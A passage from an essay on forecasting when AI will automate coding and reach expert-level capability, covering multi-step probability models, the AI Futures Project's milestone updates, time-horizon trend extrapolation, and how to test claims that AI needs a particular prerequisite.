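The probability rises because needing several achievements makes success very unlikely in the early years. If two are needed and each has a first-year chance of about 1 in 101, the chance of getting both in 1956 is only about 1 in 10,000. Davidson keeps the 100-year total the same, so later years must have a higher probability to make up for the early ones. He also tried a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order. The effect was similar but stronger, although after 50 years the yearly chance stayed within a factor of about two of the one-step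 version.

These figures reflect uncertainty about how many of the achievements researchers have already made. In the two-achievement version, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 9% if researchers had one left and 0.8% if they had both left. Davidson's 5.4% is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. The forecast therefore depends much more on how many steps remain than on how many there were at the start.

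The result also depends on holding the 100-year probability fixed. Someone who decides that AGI needs more steps than she thought might reasonably lower that probability too. Davidson says he already allowed for this when he chose a first-year chance as low as 1 in 300. He also assumes that success at one achievement is no evidence of how hard the others are, which he calls fairly unrealistic.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

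The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a sequence of milestones. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The next is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into automating coding, automating "research taste" (researchers' judgement in choosing experiments) and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

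In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the group's forecasters moved up the dates by which they thought an automated coder was as likely as not to exist. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their dates for the expert-level AI earlier by about a year and a half.

In its next update, in August, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder existing at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so pauses for safety or new regulation would make the real dates later.

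The August update also introduced a simple way to predict the first milestone from "coding uplift", the number of times faster engineers work with AI. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at the same rate, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's best guesses are that engineers now work twice as fast, that the doubling time is five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. These put an automated coder about 21 months away, in roughly spring 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. He treats a METR study's lowest figure, a 4% gain, as a rough lower limit. With that gain as the starting point, the same formula gives about 44 months.

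The group also made predictions from revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. The methods also all extend recent trends, so all three could be wrong if AI needs a step that the trends don't include.

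Halstead says that real AI research has many more stages than the group's model and that some might have to come one after another. So in a quarter of his simulations, he requires at least six months between the automated coder and the expert-level AI. This affects only the fastest scenarios, where overlooking a step would matter most. He also thinks progress in coding might slow if developers can't make AI systems trustworthy quickly enough.

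The steps may not come in a fixed order. Halstead mentions preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If this holds for research that is harder to check, AI may gain much of the research taste it needs before it can fully automate coding. He takes the results as a sign that automated coding could also arrive sooner.

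*AI 2027* is more specific than these forecasts. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a detailed story is useful even if that particular story is unlikely. *AI 2027* predicted that China's government would combine the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and its team found no sign that this had happened. Yet the team estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. A scenario can therefore get one stage wrong and still be useful for later stages that don't depend on it.

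### Extending a single trend

Other forecasts extend a trend instead of listing steps. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In its April update, the AI Futures Project called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for predicting when coding would be automated. Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half.

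The forecast date depends on the target task length. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing 80% of tasks that take a person three years to completing 80% of tasks that take one year. At one doubling every four months, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier. By August, the AI Futures Project preferred to use coding uplift, saying that nobody was sure which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. People also disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

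A forecaster can extend a trend even if further progress requires breakthroughs, because past progress already includes some. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, points out that OpenAI's o1 could follow long chains of reasoning only because of a new training method. The trend can continue if researchers keep making such discoveries at the same rate, so a forecaster who extends it is assuming that the next necessary one won't take unusually long to find.

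The forecaster also assumes that the measured tasks include everything the goal requires. The essay describes a hypothetical robot that wins Olympic gold medals in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing but can't react to other people. Its growing medal count doesn't measure that ability because it has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate, so it seems likely to win everything soon until someone notices the omission.

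The essay's examples for AI included running a class of young children, improving a struggling team and writing a tightly plotted novel. One reader replied that an AI might manage some of these once people gave it access to the team's messages or a screen in the classroom. He may be too optimistic, but it is much easier to give an AI access than to give it an ability it lacks.

A hidden requirement could make a usually accurate trend forecast badly wrong in some cases. Suppose a goal needs a time horizon 1,000 times longer than today's. That takes about ten doublings, or 40 months at four months each. Suppose it also needs a separate discovery, which researchers are already working on and which takes three years on average. About two-thirds of the time, they make the discovery within the 40 months, so it causes no delay. In the other third of cases, the discovery delays the goal by an average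 of three years beyond the 40 months. Forecasters could not tell beforehand from a smooth trend whether this delay would happen.

### Testing a claimed prerequisite

A claim that AI needs a certain step is most useful when it defines the step clearly and is made before the result is known. Past milestones show that people can easily mistake the human way of reaching a goal for the only way. Even a prediction that looks clear can be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions about AI that Ajeya Cotra had made in January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found the result more ambiguous when she looked closely. It would help to settle beforehand who will judge the result and how much human help an AI may have.

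The person making the claim should also say how the later achievement depends on the earlier one, because different kinds of dependence need different evidence. These examples use an AI that can run a research project for months:

| Claimed relation | Example of a claim | What would show that it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component dependence | It must keep learning by changing its own network | One succeeds with a fixed network and written notes |
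| Knowledge dependence | Developers must first learn from running weaker research agents | A team succeeds without building such agents or studying anyone else's |
| Support dependence | Companies must first earn money from coding agents | A government or a rich investor pays for a successful project instead |

The second claim would be the hardest to test, because a team that didn't build the weaker agents itself might still have learned from the ones other people built, as Blériot learned from the Wrights.

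The claim should also include a date, or its supporters can explain any delay by saying the missing step is still to come. Someone who thinks continual learning is necessary for months-long research could predict that no AI with a fixed network will complete such a project by the end of 2028. If none does, that will only weakly support the claim unless well-funded teams have seriously tried.
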